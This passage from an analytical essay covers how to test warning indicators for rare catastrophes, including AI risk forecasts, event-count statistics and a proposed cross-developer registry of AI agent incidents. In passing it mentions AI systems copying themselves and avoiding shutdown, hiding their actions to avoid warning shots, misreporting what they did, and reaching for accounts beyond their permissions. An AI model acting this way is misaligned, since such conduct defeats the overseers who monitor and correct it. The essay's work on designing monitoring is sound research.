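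Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They eventually rated 13 of the expert questions in full, along with ten popular questions from the platforms. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the expert ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those with later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

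The comparison favours the expert questions because of how the team picked them. It chose nine of the 13 because they had done well in the quick ratings, but chose the platform questions because many people had forecast on them. A fairer comparison would filter the platforms' questions the same way. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the platforms weren't trying to find informative questions.

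A single answer also had a large effect. The top-rated question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, the vote, the internet or similar basics. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5 per cent chance, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The formula gives that answer 25 per cent of the maximum value, while the other seven answers averaged about 0.5 per cent. Without it, the average for the seven expert questions due by 2030 would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers because, in a small group, one unusual opinion may represent a real faction.

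The ratings were unstable in other ways. The team had dropped the highest-rated question, about AI systems unintentionally killing more than a million people, after the quick round and later restored it. One superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 1 to 4.2 per cent between July 2023 and the spring of 2024.

Sometimes the two groups disagreed about what a signal would mean. If experts concluded that pathogens capable of causing extinction would soon be feasible and cheap, the superforecasters would on average nearly double their estimate of extinction from AI, while the AI experts, five of whom answered, would lower theirs by about a fifth. These conditional beliefs show only that the groups differ, and an analyst would need a record of outcomes to work out which group was reading the signal correctly.

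The same uncertainty affects "warning shots", harmful incidents that fall short of catastrophe. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one. A warning shot suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also push governments and developers to act and so lower the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that participants in its other study would lower their estimates after warning shots that killed many people, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

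### Why the best question closes only 5 per cent of the gap

That other study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

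The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 per cent.

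Such tests may still be useful warning signs, because the expected narrowing depends heavily on how much the two sides disagree about the near future, as well as on what they think the METR finding would mean. A person's average belief after hearing the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, has to equal their belief now. Otherwise they should change their mind immediately. If both sides gave the finding the same probability, neither would expect its own estimate to move on average, so the gap in percentage points couldn't be expected to narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if one question could greatly reduce the disagreement, people would already disagree less.

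In 2030 researchers can check whether the forecasters answered the nearer questions correctly and whether they changed their minds as they said they would. Even the first check takes many questions, because researchers need about 140 independent events to have a good chance of detecting that a forecaster's "60 per cent" events happen 70 per cent of the time. Neither check can show whether the change of mind was justified. The institute leaves open how far accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

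Value of information is still useful for deciding which indicators are worth monitoring, but forecasters can only find out whether they chose well by seeing what happens.

### Milder events of the same kind

An indicator of a severe event can be tested on milder events of the same kind, which usually happen more often. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common for each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a seismologist who has no magnitude 8 earthquakes to study may have a hundred of magnitude 6. Molchan and Romashkova used smaller earthquakes in this way to estimate where the very largest ones occur.

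The substitution assumes that whatever warns of mild events also warns of severe ones, and the pooled record can't show whether this is true. Suppose two of 200 events were severe, and an indicator caught 100 of the 200. Its hit rate is 0.50 whether it caught both severe events or neither.

Dividing the record by severity is more informative. In the following hypothetical example, the alarm is on for a fifth of the time.

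| Severity | Events | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Moderate | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Serious | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 | unknown |

The pooled hit rate of 0.58 almost entirely reflects the minor events. Among the serious events, luck would produce at least five hits 16 per cent of the time, so the indicator hasn't been shown to beat chance there. But a 95 per cent interval for the true hit rate for serious events runs from 0.12 to 0.62, so the indicator may work just as well for them as for minor ones. The analyst can't tell from the record whether the apparent decline in hit rate is real or, if it is, whether it continues into the last row.

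An indicator that works for minor events may fail for severe ones. The Met Office's hit rate shrank towards zero for heavier rain, even though light and heavy rain have much the same causes. Performance is even less likely to carry over when the causes differ. Many minor AI incidents may come from misconfigured permissions or a confused model that does not try to hide its actions, and an indicator that catches these may be useless against a system that does. Aldred mentions the argument that the most dangerous AI systems will probably be good at not producing warning shots.

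Even if the hit rate and false alarm rate are the same for severe events as for mild ones, a severe event is less likely to follow an alarm, because severe events have a lower base rate. A manager who has learned to trust the alarm for mild events, and trusts it as much for severe ones, would greatly overestimate the chance of a severe event.

Mild events are most useful for eliminating candidate indicators. If proponents say an indicator detects a general loss of control over AI agents, but it can't predict the small failures that happen every week, they need to explain why it would predict large ones.

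### What to fix before a test begins

A prospective test fixes everything before anyone knows the outcomes. For a yes-or-no alarm, that means writing down the following.

1. The indicator's formula, its data source and its threshold, calculated from past data only.
2. When an alarm starts, how long it lasts and which places or systems it covers.
3. What counts as an event, which record will decide, and when several events count as one.
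4. The reference model the indicator has to beat.
5. The score, the pass mark and the point at which the test ends.
6. Every indicator and version that enters the test, including those that later fail.
7. What happens if data arrive late, a case is disputed or somebody acts on an alarm.

People tend to overlook the need to decide in advance when the test will end. Suppose an indicator has no skill, its alarm is on for a fifth of the time, and the analyst plans to wait for 17 events. If the analyst runs a binomial test only at the end, the indicator will pass by luck about 4 per cent of the time. If the analyst instead checks after each event and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, it will pass about 11 per cent of the time. Hits on the first two events are enough to pass, since the chance of that is 0.2², or 4 per cent.

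People who judge the events should have no stake in the result and shouldn't know when the alarms were on. They also need evidence other than the indicator. Google DeepMind's record of alerts meets none of these conditions, because the company judges its own alerts. Where judgement is unavoidable, two people can classify each case separately and publish how often they agree.

Seismologists built this separation into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international network of testing centres. Forecasters submit software instead of a list of predictions. A centre runs the software on a fixed schedule, gives every competitor the same earthquake data and stores each forecast with the time it was made. It then checks the forecasts against an earthquake catalogue that the forecasters don't control, using tests it announced beforehand. Forecasters who want to improve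 a method have to enter the new version separately, with a new record.

These rules would have prevented most of the arguments about the RTP algorithm, because an alarm would have counted only if it had a time window, a minimum magnitude and a time stamp from before the earthquake.

### How many events a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that an indicator with real skill will pass it. Take an indicator with a true hit rate of 50 per cent and alarms that cover 20 per cent of the time. With 17 independent events, the binomial test at the 5 per cent level requires seven hits. A worthless indicator gets that many 3.8 per cent of the time, and this one does so 83 per cent of the time. With 16 events its chance of passing is only 77 per cent, so 17 is the smallest number that gives 80 per cent power. (An eighteenth event would briefly make things worse, because the pass mark rises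 to eight hits and the power drops to 76 per cent.)

If 50 indicators are tested together, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 0.05 to 0.001. The same indicator then needs 17 hits out of 39 events. Testing 50 times as many indicators takes a little more than twice as many events, because each additional event makes a long run of lucky hits much less likely.

| Alarm fraction | True hit rate | Events needed, one indicator | Events needed, 50 indicators |
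|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 10 |
| 5% | 50% | 5 | 12 |
| 20% | 50% | 17 | 39 |
| 20% | 30% | about 120 | about 280 |

The number of events needed to test an indicator depends far more on how good the indicator is than on how many rival indicators there are. If an indicator catches 30 per cent of events when chance would catch 20, a test with 17 events will usually fail to detect the difference, so failing such a test doesn't show that an indicator is worthless.

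Collecting 17 cases would take 170 years for an event that happens once a decade, but less than two years for one that happens ten times a year. The events must be independent, so a burst of incidents with a single cause counts as one. The alarm also has to switch on and off many times during the test. If it comes on once and stays on for a fifth of the period, the result depends mostly on whether many events happened to fall in that one stretch.

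### A registry for AI indicators

Actual breaches by AI agents are too rare to test many indicators. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. At that rate, it would take about 800,000 runs to find 17 incidents and about 1.8 million to find 39. Attempts that a safeguard stops are likely to be more common, and a developer can log them automatically.

The next table sketches an entry for a registry that several developers could share.

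| What to fix | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A safeguard blocks an agent from using an account or system outside its permissions, and reviewers confirm the attempt |
| Unit of count | One developer in one week |
| Indicator | Share of a random sample of agent runs in which the model misreports what it did |
| Alarm | On for a week if the previous week's share was higher than in 80 per cent of the 52 weeks before it |
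| Judges | Two outside reviewers who see the blocked attempts but not the indicator |
| Reference model | An alarm after every week with an event and after every new model release, thinned to cover the same share of time |
| Clusters | Attempts with the same cause within four weeks count as one event |
| End of test | After 39 independent events |

The threshold is relative to each developer's recent past, which makes a permanent alarm less likely. But the alarm could still stay on if misreporting rose steadily for a year, and the test would then have to show that the alarm beats the reference model during the rise. Agents also have more chances to cause an event in a busy week, so the alarm fraction should weight each week by its number of agent runs, just as seismologists weight regions by their past earthquakes.

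Ten developers would provide 520 developer-weeks a year. If one week in ten contained an event, that would be 52 event weeks. But if each cause, such as a flawed model used by several teams, accounted for three event weeks on average, there would be only about 17 independent events a year. That is enough to test one indicator but not 50. Testing 50 would take a little over two years.

The safeguard that detects the events must stay the same throughout, or the count of events will rise whenever engineers improve the safeguard. Developers will want to improve it, so they could keep the old version running silently in parallel and use only its log for the test. They would also have to commit, before seeing their results, to publishing them. If developers with embarrassing results could withdraw, the remaining record would be as selective as the published studies of radon.

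Some developers will respond to an alarm by restricting their agents, which may prevent the event. Because a blocked attempt does no harm, the registry can withhold a random half of the alarms from developers until the test is over and score the indicator on the withheld alarms. Comparing these with the disclosed alarms would also show how much the developers' responses helped.

The registry should keep logging alarms for severe events too, even though it can't score them yet. If a severe event happened, the log would show which alarms were on beforehand, at thresholds that nobody could have adjusted afterwards. A single hit would still be weak evidence, because it is significant at the 5 per cent level only if the alarm is on for no more than 5 per cent of the time.
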